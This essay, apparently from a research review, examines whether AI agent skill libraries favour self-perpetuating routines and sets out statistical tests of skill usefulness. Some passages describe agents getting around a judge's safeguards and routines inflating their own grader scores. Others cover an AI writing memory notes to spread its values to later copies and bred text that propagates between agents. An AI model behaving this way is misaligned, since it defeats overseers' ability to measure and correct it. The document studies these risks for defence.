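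Terence Soule and James Foster pointed out an asymmetry in crossover. If a useless branch has ten instructions, crossover can remove at most ten without touching working code, but it can insert a piece of any size in their place. Offspring that escape damage therefore gain more code than they lose, on average. Stephen Dignum and Poli later argued that crossover produces many very short programs, which score badly. Selection removes them, so the average length rises even if useless code offers no protection.

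An experiment by Sean Luke in 2000 counts against protection as the main cause of growth. When he prevented one common kind of effect-free code from spreading, programs grew more. Luke concluded that this code was a symptom of growth rather than its cause. Useless code could still protect programs once it is there, and several of these mechanisms could operate together.

This dispute matters for agent libraries because all the explanations predict the same visible result, a population full of code that does nothing, but the code contributes to its own survival only in the first explanation. Useless text that lasts for months in a skill library could likewise be protecting the routine that contains it, or it could just be attached to something useful.

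### How agent libraries differ

H59 depended on other heuristics to make good conjectures, the overgeneral rule depended on the rewards from X, and the useless instructions depended on the working program that contained them. This dependence limits how far they can spread before the system's results suffer, but it also makes them hard to notice, because the system still succeeds at some tasks. Each benefited because the system measured something other than its own contribution.

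In many agent libraries, a stored routine can't do what H59 did, because a separate program keeps the scores and the routine can't change them. It could do so if routines run as code with permission to edit the library's files. Some of the robot-control agents in SEAR got around the barrier protecting their judge, so keeping scores in a separate file may not be enough. A routine can also influence its score without changing any record if the model that grades the work reads the routine's text.

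Agent libraries resemble classifier systems most closely in how they share credit, but they have much less data. Classifier systems typically learn over thousands of trials that each take little compute and in which the same states recur. In SEAR, even the reused skills averaged only a few imports each, far too few to estimate an average error for each skill. XCS also requires every rule to make a numerical prediction. Most agent libraries store only a description and perhaps a score for each skill, though *Skill-V* comes closer to XCS by stating a prediction for each one.

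The analogy with genetic programming is the loosest. Crossover cuts programs at random, while a model that refines a routine may recognise useless text and delete it. A redundant sentence in a written procedure also takes up context and may change what the model does, whereas an instruction behind a condition that is never true does nothing when the program runs.

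## Whether agent libraries favour self-perpetuating routines

H59 and the overgeneral rules of classifier systems persisted for reasons other than usefulness. A routine in a modern library could do the same in at least five ways. A routine that persists in one of these ways could still be useful.

| Path to persistence | Example in the invoice library | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description that matches too many tasks | "Extract data from business documents" | Present agents retrieve such routines too often, but their survival is untested |
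| An effect on the routine's own score | A comment that makes the grader more likely to approve | A complete case only in an older system |
| Outputs that the system saves as copies | A finished run that repeats the routine's steps | Present agents make such copies |
| Keeping alternatives from being tried | A check that reports success whatever happened | Present agents, including one well-documented case |
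| Other routines coming to depend on it | A file-reading function that forty routines call | Argument only |

### Broad descriptions in a growing library

*Skill++* (2026) provides the best evidence that descriptions can displace useful routines. The researchers expanded a library in stages from 27 skills to 731 and tested it on up to 198 programming tasks, each of which needed three to five particular skills. For each task, a model chose five skills from their names and descriptions alone. It found every skill needed on 92.5% of tasks when the library held 87 skills and on 36.4% when it held 731, although neither the model nor the older skills had changed.

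At the final size, the researchers counted 200 errors in which a needed skill was missing. In 46% of them, a similar new skill had taken its place, and in another 41.5%, unrelated or redundant skills had filled the available places. General-purpose skills that the task didn't need, such as "python-best-practices", caused 47 of the 200 errors. These skills are real counterparts of the toy library's broad routines.

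The researchers audited 85 of the new skills that the model had selected and found 18 whose descriptions didn't match their contents. All 18 overstated what the skill could do. Exaggeration may have helped these skills get selected, but publishers may exaggerate just as often when describing skills that the model passed over, which the audit didn't cover.

The researchers then rewrote the new skills' names and descriptions without changing their contents. Each rewritten description began with how the skill differed from the most similar older one, and listed related work that it did not cover. With 731 skills in the library, the model then found everything it needed on 76.3% of tasks, so the original descriptions must have caused much of the displacement. The new skills also ranked first slightly more often on requests that suited them (56.9%, up from 51.9%), so the vaguer originals had put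 them ahead of better-suited skills without improving their ranking on suitable requests.

This experiment is a worst case, because the researchers chose new skills that a model was likely to confuse with the old ones. When they added the same number of skills at random, the share of tasks with every needed skill fell only from 97.0% to 84.3%. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also found that similar skills can lower accuracy even when the library stays the same size. A model always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills, but it made mistakes when some of the 20 had similar descriptions although they did different things, such as adding numbers and averaging them.

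Agents that can choose not to load a skill seem to fail differently. In tests with up to 30 skills, *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most failures in the larger libraries were runs in which the agent used no skill. Agents rarely chose a wrong skill, and did so mainly when descriptions were broad and overlapping. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports the same pattern as libraries grow, and found that hiding irrelevant descriptions largely restored the use of relevant skills. An irrelevant description can therefore stop an agent from using a good skill, even if the irrelevant skill is never used itself. A rule that deletes unused skills might then remove both the irrelevant skill and the good one.

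*Skill++* never deleted anything, so it shows an advantage in retrieval but not in survival. In a system that deletes the least-used routines, the retrieval advantage would become a survival advantage.

### Scores, copies and blocked alternatives

H59 is still the clearest case of a rule that raised its own score. The Echo Gap comes close, but Asadolahi and colleagues did not trace the inflated scores to any feature of the stored queries. They cite research showing that model judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. A routine that makes the agent produce long reports might therefore earn higher grades than an equally accurate routine that produces a single figure. Researchers could test this prediction but have not yet observed the effect.

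The evidence of copying is much better, especially the distinctive names that passed from notes into programs in SEAR. Because copies make a bad routine harder to remove, Wang and colleagues tried storing less in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their method, Anti-Persistence, writes general rules for the current task, discards them afterwards and keeps only the log. An error can still pass from one log to the next, although Wang and colleagues stress that it need not multiply. To show that copying makes a routine self-perpetuating, researchers would also need evidence that some feature other than merit gets it copied more often than its rivals. In SEAR, most of the heavily reused skills seemed useful.

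In SEAR, a faulty success test stopped the robot from attempting another grasp. This is the best example of a stored belief that kept an agent from trying alternatives.

Plan caching has a similar effect by design, because the expensive model doesn't write a new plan while a template matches. A wrong template for a common request could therefore stay in the cache indefinitely if nobody checked the answers. The Darwinian Memory System reduces this risk by occasionally making a fresh attempt.

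Of the ways a routine might perpetuate itself, having other routines depend on it has the least evidence. Many later programs in SEAR relied on the same bowl-gripping skill, but nothing suggests that the skill was bad or that this reliance protected it. Whether reliance protects a routine depends on the pruning rule. If every call from another routine counts as a use, a function that forty routines call will look valuable even if the agent never chooses it directly. If these calls don't count, the system may delete the function and then attribute the resulting failures to the forty routines.

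### Blind advantages and deliberate notes

All five paths can work without anyone intending the result. For example, if a model merges two invoice routines and the merged routine has a vaguer description, it may be retrieved more often.

An agent can also write something to influence what it does later, and in many systems this is the purpose of memory. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives its agent two memory files, one for what happened and one for what it has learned. According to its heading, the second file is meant to guide future behaviour, and the agent should imagine its future self reading it.

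Deliberate writing is therefore not a warning sign in itself. Suppose the invoice agent writes "always use this routine, even if someone suggests another". It may have found that the alternatives lose data, in which case the note helps with the task. But an agent trying to preserve its own way of working, whether or not that helps, could write exactly the same note.

The two cases also differ in speed. A blind advantage has to build up over many retrievals or copies, whereas an agent that knows how its memory works can put a note where the system will always load it, so the note takes effect at the next task.

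### The behavioural selection model

AI safety researchers have a general argument, called the behavioural selection model, for expecting self-perpetuating cognitive patterns. Cognitive patterns are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the AI would act differently without it. During training, patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour gain influence, so we should expect an AI to end up with patterns that cause their own selection, including some that its developers did not intend.

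The argument leaves open what these patterns aim at. An AI might earn high reward because it wants reward, because it wants power later and earning reward keeps it in service, or because it has a collection of narrow habits that happen to be rewarded. In the basic model, all three could do equally well in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards.

Selection can also act only on patterns that arise in the first place. Current models don't use every trick that would raise their reward, often because they never tried it during training. Proponents of the selection model compare selection to updating a prior belief on new evidence. A pattern that starts out very unlikely needs strong or prolonged selection to become common.

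The model is mainly about training, but its proponents also discuss memories that many copies of an AI can read and write. Applied to a library, it implies that a routine will gain influence if its effects cause it to be retrieved more often, scored higher or deleted later, as in the five paths. It also predicts that useful routines will spread wherever the rules reward usefulness. It gives no reason to think that the other paths are stronger, and it doesn't estimate how long any of this would take.

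### Whether memory could spread rare values

A related argument appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2025. Suppose an AI behaves well in nearly all situations but occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. On one of those occasions, it writes a note encouraging later copies to share its concern. Copies that read the note become more likely to write similar ones, and the rare attitude becomes common. Values about the distant future might be especially likely to spread this way, because they give an AI a reason to influence its successors.

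Tests before release could miss the problem because the AI rarely acts on the value at that point, and developers can't easily simulate the memories that build up over months of real use. Still, the argument's proponent called the risk speculative, knew of no clear example, and was unsure what kind of memory the values would spread through.

In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that selection among memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. If reinforcement learning has not made a model seek power, the critic reasoned, a milder process probably won't either. The critic thought memories were more likely to spread faults that training has already revealed, such as careless work or cheating on tests.

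The critic also doubted that text could change a model so much. A memory affects behaviour only through the model's fixed weights, so there are limits to what it can make an AI do. The critic expected that even a deliberate search wouldn't find notes that turn current models into patient schemers.

Memories that serve distant goals are also at a disadvantage, because memories that lead to quick reuse can multiply many times before the slower ones pay off. Judging memories over long periods slows selection down. A system that keeps memories according to how well they serve six-month projects can complete only two rounds of selection a year.

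The defender of the argument agreed that safe training lowers the risk, but said that during use an AI has more reason than during training to think about influencing later copies. In use, its work remains and later copies may continue the same project, whereas in training almost nothing it does matters after the episode ends, except through changes to its weights. Another participant noted that if many copies learn separately for months, there are more chances for one to go wrong and affect the rest. The forum post *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* similarly argues, also without observational evidence, that long-term goals are hard to remove from a group of models once one model has passed them to others.

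### Experiments with text that spreads

Later evidence shows that text can spread through agents' memories, at least when someone selects it for that purpose. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise passages over several generations and kept the versions that spread best from agent to agent. In one set-up, an agent carrying the text exchanged messages with a fresh agent. The system then wiped the second agent's conversation history, leaving only its files, and paired it with another fresh agent. Some texts kept spreading through ten such meetings.

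When an agent saved the text in a file that the system loaded into the agent's instructions at every start, the text reached the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary file. The rate for ordinary files was lower mostly because the agent never tried to pass the text on. A file that the system always loads is the extreme case of a description that matches every task.

In several runs, the text's original message faded, but the text kept spreading just as well. One text about the rights of AI systems gradually became a custom in which agents acknowledged and recorded one another. The part that caused copying lasted, which fits the reply that patient values would lose out to faster-spreading ones.

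The results also partly support the reply about fixed weights. Harmful texts spread less readily than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the harmful texts tested. But some did spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, so the protection varies between models. All of these models are now old. Every successful text contained explicit instructions to pass it on. A one-paragraph warning almost completely stopped the texts from spreading, and more than 150 attempts to breed one that could get around the warning produced none that spread beyond one agent.

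Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 that seemed designed to spread in this way, but no clear case of one passing through a series of agents. A few accounts produced most of the traffic, and other activity soon faded when they stopped posting. The researchers describe the risk as real but currently limited. Their experiments don't show that such text would arise without anyone breeding it, or that it would spread within a single agent's skill library.

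### How fast a feature could spread

A simple population model roughly estimates how long the blind process would take. Suppose a library always holds 200 routines, and one of them acquires a feature, such as a vaguer description, that gives it 5% more successors than the others on average. In each turnover, the library replaces all 200 routines with copies of existing ones.

The feature usually dies out. While only one routine has it, luck matters much more than a 5% advantage, because that routine may leave no successors. In a standard version of the model, where the number of successors varies at random, such a feature disappears about 90% of the time.

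If the feature survives, each turnover multiplies the ratio of routines with it to routines without it by about 1.05. To take over the library, that ratio has to rise from about 1/200 to about 200, a factor of 40,000. With s for the advantage and N for the number of routines, the time this takes is about

(2/s) ln N = (2/0.05) × ln 200 ≈ 212 turnovers

This calculation treats growth as smooth. Features that survive have usually had a lucky start, which brings the average down to about 140.

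For present agents, 212 turnovers is a very long time. With the strict evaluator and both deletion rules, EHRAgent saved about 1,026 new cases over 2,392 questions and finished with 248, so its library turned over roughly four times. At that rate, reaching 212 would take more than 120,000 questions.

The estimate assumes that the library's size and the feature's advantage stay constant, that every new routine is an exact copy of one old routine, and that no competing feature appears. The size of the advantage matters most. In the toy library, broad routines left three times as many successors as narrow ones, and a feature with that advantage would need only about ten turnovers.

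Imperfect copying can stop the spread. If rewriting removes the feature from a share u of its copies, each turnover multiplies the ratio by 1.05 × (1 − u), so losing it from about 4.8% of copies cancels a 5% advantage. This may be why selection in the *Mind Viruses* experiments favoured texts that agents copied word for word.

Rewriting can also spread a feature far faster. If a developer asks a model to tidy up all 200 descriptions and it rewrites every one in the same broad style, that style reaches the whole library in one step, even if it gives no advantage. The cause is the model's tendency to write broad descriptions, not selection among routines. Another rewrite can reverse the change just as easily, as the more specific descriptions in *Skill++* show.

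### A capable system that runs for years

A much more capable system might have a far larger library, but size makes little difference to the time required. With a million routines and the same 5% advantage, the formula gives about 553 turnovers, or 23 days if the library turned over every hour.

A larger library also lets selection act on smaller advantages. Among 200 routines, an advantage of 0.1% hardly matters because chance outweighs it. Among a million, a feature with that advantage could take over in about 27,600 turnovers of the library, or a little over three years at one turnover an hour. Only about one such feature in 500 would survive its early stages, but a system that writes a million routines an hour would give rare features many chances to appear.

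The system can counteract this selection by inspecting and editing its own library. A feature with a 5% advantage will decline if a review removes more than about 4.8% of the routines that have it in each turnover. Even a fairly careless review would be enough if the system repeated it. A feature with a threefold advantage is much harder to control, because each review would have to remove more than two-thirds of the routines that have it.

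Current agents are not very good at this kind of maintenance. Zhang and colleagues studied puzzle-solving agents and concluded that current agents don't reliably turn past runs into stable, reusable lessons over long periods. A more capable system could probably do better, and would benefit from doing so, because poor routines would waste its time. It might also rely less on its library if it could work out most methods from scratch.

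However, a review can remove only what the reviewer recognises. The warning in the *Mind Viruses* experiments worked because the texts contained open instructions to spread. A vague description contains no such instructions, and it may look reasonable to the model that wrote it. If the review always misses one kind of self-perpetuating feature, that kind can keep spreading, however many others the review catches.

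The population model no longer applies if the system aims to preserve a particular value or method, because it could then write that preference into the entire library in a single edit. Developers could still use the safeguard proposed in the LessWrong argument, which is to keep a copy of the original model without access to the shared memory and use it to monitor the others.

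## How to test whether a routine persists because it helps

Even if a routine has lasted for months and tasks using it usually succeed, it may not be helping. It could have persisted because its description is broad or its score is inflated. To find out whether it helps, a developer has to know how the agent would have done on the same tasks without it.

### Ninety per cent with it, ninety-two without

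Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices, 600 of them clean scans and 400 poor ones. It retrieves a certain routine for every clean scan and never for a poor one. It succeeds on 540 clean scans (90%) and 200 poor ones (50%), so the routine seems to have a 40-point advantage. But without the routine, the agent would have succeeded on 552 of the clean scans (92%). The routine has caused 12 extra failures, and the apparent advantage comes entirely from the easier tasks:

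apparent advantage (+40) = effect of the routine (−2) + difference in difficulty (+42)

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools, cites Cho and Park's finding that agents succeeded more often on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't. Cho and Park also found that the agents did worse on the tasks where they retrieved a skill than they did on those same tasks with skills switched off.

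Even comparing runs of the same task can mislead, as Zhang explains, because the agent may decide partway through whether to retrieve anything. Suppose a web page fails to load in half of all runs, and the agent retrieves a routine only when that happens. It succeeds in 40% of runs where the page fails and 90% of the others, whether or not it uses the routine. Runs that used the routine then have a 40% success rate, while runs with the library switched off average 65%. The routine appears to lower the success rate by 25 percentage points, although it has no effect.

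### Withholding routines at random

A better test is to let the retriever choose a routine as usual, then toss a coin to decide whether the agent receives it. The coin toss doesn't depend on the task or on how the run is going, so on average the two groups of runs differ only in whether the agent received the routine.

The developer also has to decide whether to leave the withheld routine's place in the prompt empty or fill it with the next routine in the ranking. Filling it is more relevant to pruning because it compares the routine with an alternative rather than with nothing. If the system withholds one invoice routine but the agent follows a near-copy, the withheld one will seem useless.

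The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the routine.

| Success without the routine | Success with it | Runs needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
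| 85% | 90% | 680 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 92% | 90% | 3,210 |

Detecting a 5-point effect therefore takes about 1,400 to 3,100 uses in total, and detecting the 2-point harm in the invoice example would take more than 6,000. The reused skills in SEAR averaged about three uses each. A very large effect can show up quickly, though. In *Is this machine playing?*, the researchers erased from an agent's memory files every mention of throwing a rock hard enough to break it into extra building blocks. Over five one-hour runs, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on three other goals did not change.

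The main drawback of withholding a routine is that the agent loses its benefit. If a routine raises success from 50% to 55%, withholding it 1,560 times loses about 78 successes. Withholding it from only a tenth of uses reduces the loss to about 44, but the test then needs 8,700 uses instead of 3,100. If the agent can repeat each task with and without the routine, differences in difficulty between tasks matter less. For example, if half the tasks have a 10% success rate and half have a 90% rate, about 560 runs in each group are enough. Repeating tasks is easy on a benchmark, but an agent that enters a real invoice twice might cause the company to pay it twice.

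Even in a randomised test, a biased grader's undeserved approvals would count as a benefit of the routine, so the outcome has to come from an independent check like those used to correct stored scores. The test also measures only the immediate effect. An agent without its usual routine may do worse at first but find a better method after several attempts. To detect that, a developer would have to remove the routine from some copies of the library and keep it in others for a long period.

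### Testing a hundred skills at once

A developer can test many routines in the same runs by randomly including or excluding each one independently. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Skills Help*, using AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated consumer apps. They drew 12 random subsets of a library, giving each skill a 40% chance of inclusion, and ran the agent on 15 tasks with every subset. These 180 runs produced estimates for all 103 skills in GPT-5.1's library. However, the random error in a skill's estimated average effect was roughly 7 points, so the test could not reliably detect a 5-point effect.

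Wang and colleagues focused more on how a skill's effect differed between tasks. One skill told the agent to match names to contacts before requesting payments. It seemed to raise success by 50 points on one kind of task and lower it by 67 on another, and its average effect was −3 points. They report that over 90% of skills varied by at least 40 points between tasks. But their own simulation shows that nearly every skill would vary that much by chance with only 12 subsets.

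Results on new tasks are better evidence that the estimates contain some real information. When the system hid skills that had seemed harmful on similar tasks, GPT-5.1's success on new tasks rose from 69.9% to 77.4%. When it hid the skills that had seemed most helpful instead, performance fell by 4.7 points.

A routine's measured benefit also depends on whether other routines are withheld during the same test. Suppose two duplicate routines each raise success from 60% to 80%, and having both is no better than having one. If the system withholds only one at a time, both seem useless, and a developer who deleted both for that reason would bring success back down to 60%. If the system withholds each one independently half the time, each seems to add 10 percentage points, because its duplicate is missing in half the trials.

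### Crediting single skills during training

Zhu and colleagues randomly withheld skills while training a small model. Training already involves several attempts at each task, so giving a skill to only some of them requires no extra runs. The system compares attempts with and without the skill on each task, then combines the results, giving more weight to tasks with more attempts and a more even split between the two groups. Older comparisons count for less because the model changes as it learns.

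The system does not delete a new skill until that skill has been through a minimum number of comparisons. Its ranking formula also gives a bonus to skills it has seldom selected, so a new skill can get a trial even if older ones have better records. These rules address the disadvantage that a new routine faces when retrieval depends on past use.

The system removes a skill as harmful only when the whole likely range for its usefulness is below zero. It removed one skill this way, with a measured usefulness of −0.11. Most deletions happened under a less strict rule, which applied when the library was over its size limit. The system then deleted skills that had passed the minimum and had a measured usefulness of zero or less, starting with the lowest. A slightly useful skill could therefore be deleted because of bad luck in its comparisons.

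The model's success on simulated household tasks fell from 78.1% to 61.7% in a version that gave or withheld all the retrieved skills together, which suggests that crediting skills individually matters a great deal. But the estimates for skills with the most evidence clustered near zero, and extreme estimates tended to come from skills with few comparisons, so many skills in this library may have differed very little in usefulness.

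This method suits training better than ordinary use, because a deployed agent rarely attempts the same task several times.

### Tests of whole libraries

Most other designs compare whole sets of skills, as SEAR did when it ran the same models with an empty library. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent program on 87 tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. Skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

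In three of the combinations, agents also wrote their own skills for each task and then tried to solve it using only those. Success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas curated skills had raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. These results replace earlier benchmark figures, cited in Jiang and colleagues' survey, in which self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points. The two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the current set shares 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks have changed.

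The result for self-written skills is weak evidence about libraries built from experience, because the agents wrote the skills before attempting the task. Li and colleagues found that some agents never found the skills they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some skills contained errors stated with confidence. The gain from curated skills is probably larger than it would be on typical tasks, since reviewers rejected tasks where results did not differ measurably between conditions. Agents did worse on thirteen tasks with curated skills, but the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance.

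*SkillsBench* can't separate the quality of a skill from the agent's ability to find it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) addresses this by testing the same curated skills under three conditions. Agents had to load all of them, could choose which to load, or had to find them among distracting skills. Performance dropped substantially across the three conditions.

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, tested whether it matters which entries an agent gets from a library of facts and skills. They froze the library so that the agent couldn't change it, then ran a small model on 100 new household tasks. The model succeeded on 75% of tasks with relevant entries and 58% with random entries of the same types and about the same length. Because the lengths were similar, extra text alone doesn't explain the difference. With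 only 100 tasks, the real advantage could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

Success was 72% when past episodes replaced the skills and the facts stayed the same. The 3-point difference could easily be chance in a sample this small, although the version with skills added about 62% less text to the prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing any memory both with unprocessed logs and with no memory. The frozen test had no version without memory, so it is unclear whether the random entries lowered success and made the relevant ones look better. Xu and Wang acknowledge that their scores can't isolate one skill's contribution, because every entry shown to the agent gets the same credit.

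### Keeping only changes that pass a test

Some systems decide what enters the library by using held-out tasks, which the agent did not learn from. In *Selm*, a revised library replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a held-out set. Without this check, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a spreadsheet benchmark fell from 56.5% to 42.5%, slightly below its 44.3% with no skills. But the check applies to the whole library, and a single revision can add up to five skills and edit three, so a useless skill can get in alongside a good one, much as useless code spread alongside useful code in genetic programming.

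*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small group of the best versions of an agent. A new version, with one skill added or changed, enters if it beats the weakest member or if the group still has room. For the task of answering questions about US Treasury documents, it compared versions using only 17 held-out questions. If the agent has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a change with no effect has about a 43% chance of scoring higher than the version before it.

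The researchers measured the final gains on separate questions, so lucky results on those 17 did not inflate them. On the Treasury questions, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.9% after they combined skills from several runs. They also tested one skill alone, a procedure for searching thoroughly before answering, on a benchmark it had not been written for. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, but this was measured on 128 questions, far too few to rule out chance for a gain of that size.

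### Why skills stop working

Held-out tests show whether a library helps, but not why it fails. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 528 matched sets of three runs. The success rate was 59.1% with no stored experience, 55.9% with cleaned-up logs, and 61.9% with a skill written from the same logs. The skills were clearly better than the logs, but their 2.8-point lead over no stored experience is too small to be conclusive.

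Skills could substantially lower an agent's success rate when whoever wrote them didn't know which logs recorded failures. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded half the time without a skill. With skills written from three successful logs and two failed ones, it succeeded 74.6% of the time if the logs were labelled as successes or failures, and 40.0% if they weren't. A model judge attributed 10% of outcomes in the 528 skill runs to the agent misapplying or ignoring the skill, for example by following it after its assumptions no longer held.

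Jiang and colleagues also increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100. Intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills the agents used, yet the success rate barely changed, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related skills may have helped almost as much as the intended ones, or skills may have made little difference on these tasks. Only runs without skills could separate these explanations. Either way, scoring skills by use count in a library of 100 would mostly favour skills other than the intended ones.

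### The same routine under different descriptions

None of these designs tests whether a routine's wording helps it survive. To find out, a developer could start 40 copies of the same library and give one routine a narrow description in half of them and a broad one in the other half, keeping the procedure itself identical. Suppose that after six months of similar tasks, the routine survives in 6 of the 20 libraries with the narrow description and 14 of those with the broad one. If the description had no effect, a gap this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the description probably made the difference.

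The copies need to be separate because routines in one library compete with each other, and a lucky start for one can affect all the rest.

The broad description might survive longer because it is self-perpetuating or because it brought a useful routine to more tasks. Randomly withholding the routine can distinguish the two by showing how much each version helps. Suppose the narrow version adds 10 percentage points to the success rate over 100 uses, or 10 extra successes, while the broad version adds 1 point over 300 uses, or 3 extra successes. The broad version would then be surviving more often while helping less. The same method would work for testing a comment such as "checked against the schema".

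When the *Skill++* researchers rewrote their skills' descriptions, they tested the effect on retrieval but not on survival.

### Lifetimes if all routines were equally good

Some routines will last much longer than others even if none is better. If a library of 200 routines loses a random fifth of those remaining each week, about 21 of the original routines will be left after ten weeks and two after twenty. Pruning by use count can spread the lifetimes even further, because routines that happen to be used early build up counts that protect them from removal.

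To judge whether real lifetimes reflect quality, a developer could replay the library's history with quality removed:

- keep the real tasks, descriptions, and dates on which routines entered;
- apply the same retrieval and pruning rules;
- decide each success at random, using the average rate for that kind of task, whichever routine the agent used.

A thousand replays would give a range of lifetimes for each routine. Differences within these ranges need no explanation beyond luck, age and wording. If the routines that random withholding found useful outlast their ranges, quality has probably helped them persist. (The same usefulness figures could also replace success rates in the Price equation.)

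The replay can't predict what the agent would have written after a different history, so it suits a plan cache better than a library that a model constantly rewrites. Zhu and colleagues followed individual skills from admission to deletion but did not compare their lifetimes with such a baseline. Because so many of the study's estimates were close to zero, it would be reasonable to start by assuming that the skills in that library are equally good.

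### Harm on rare tasks

Averages can hide a routine that is harmless on most tasks and harmful on a few. Suppose a routine lowers success from 90% to 40% on one task in 200 and has no effect on the rest. It lowers average success by a quarter of a percentage point, which would take about 230,000 runs in each group to detect. A held-out set of 17 random tasks has an 8% chance of containing at least one of the affected tasks, and a set of 100 has a 39% chance.

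| Design | What it can detect | What it could easily miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random withholding | One routine's average effect where the agent retrieves it | Rare harm, and better methods the agent would have found later |
| Zhu and colleagues | One skill's effect as the model learns | Rare harm, and small effects |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of all the skills supplied for a task | Which skill caused the effect, and harm outside the 87 tasks |
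| Xu and Wang | Whether relevant entries beat random ones | One skill's effect, and rare harm |
| *Selm*, and Alzubi and colleagues | Changes that greatly lower the held-out score | Useless changes that pass by luck, and harm absent from the held-out tasks |
| Altered descriptions | Persistence caused by wording | Persistence caused by the procedure itself |
| Equal-quality replay | Whether lifetimes differ more than luck and wording would explain | Rare harm that never affected a recorded score |

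If the developer knows which tasks are at risk, the test needs far fewer runs. About 20 runs with the routine and 20 without, all on the rare kind of task, would usually reveal a fall in success rate from 90% to 40%. The annual bank check should be tested this way, because withholding it from a real payment could cost the company £50,000. A developer could instead plant altered bank details in a test copy of the payment system and compare how often the agent catches them with and without the routine.

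This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. For other dangers, a long record without failures gives limited reassurance, because 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1%.
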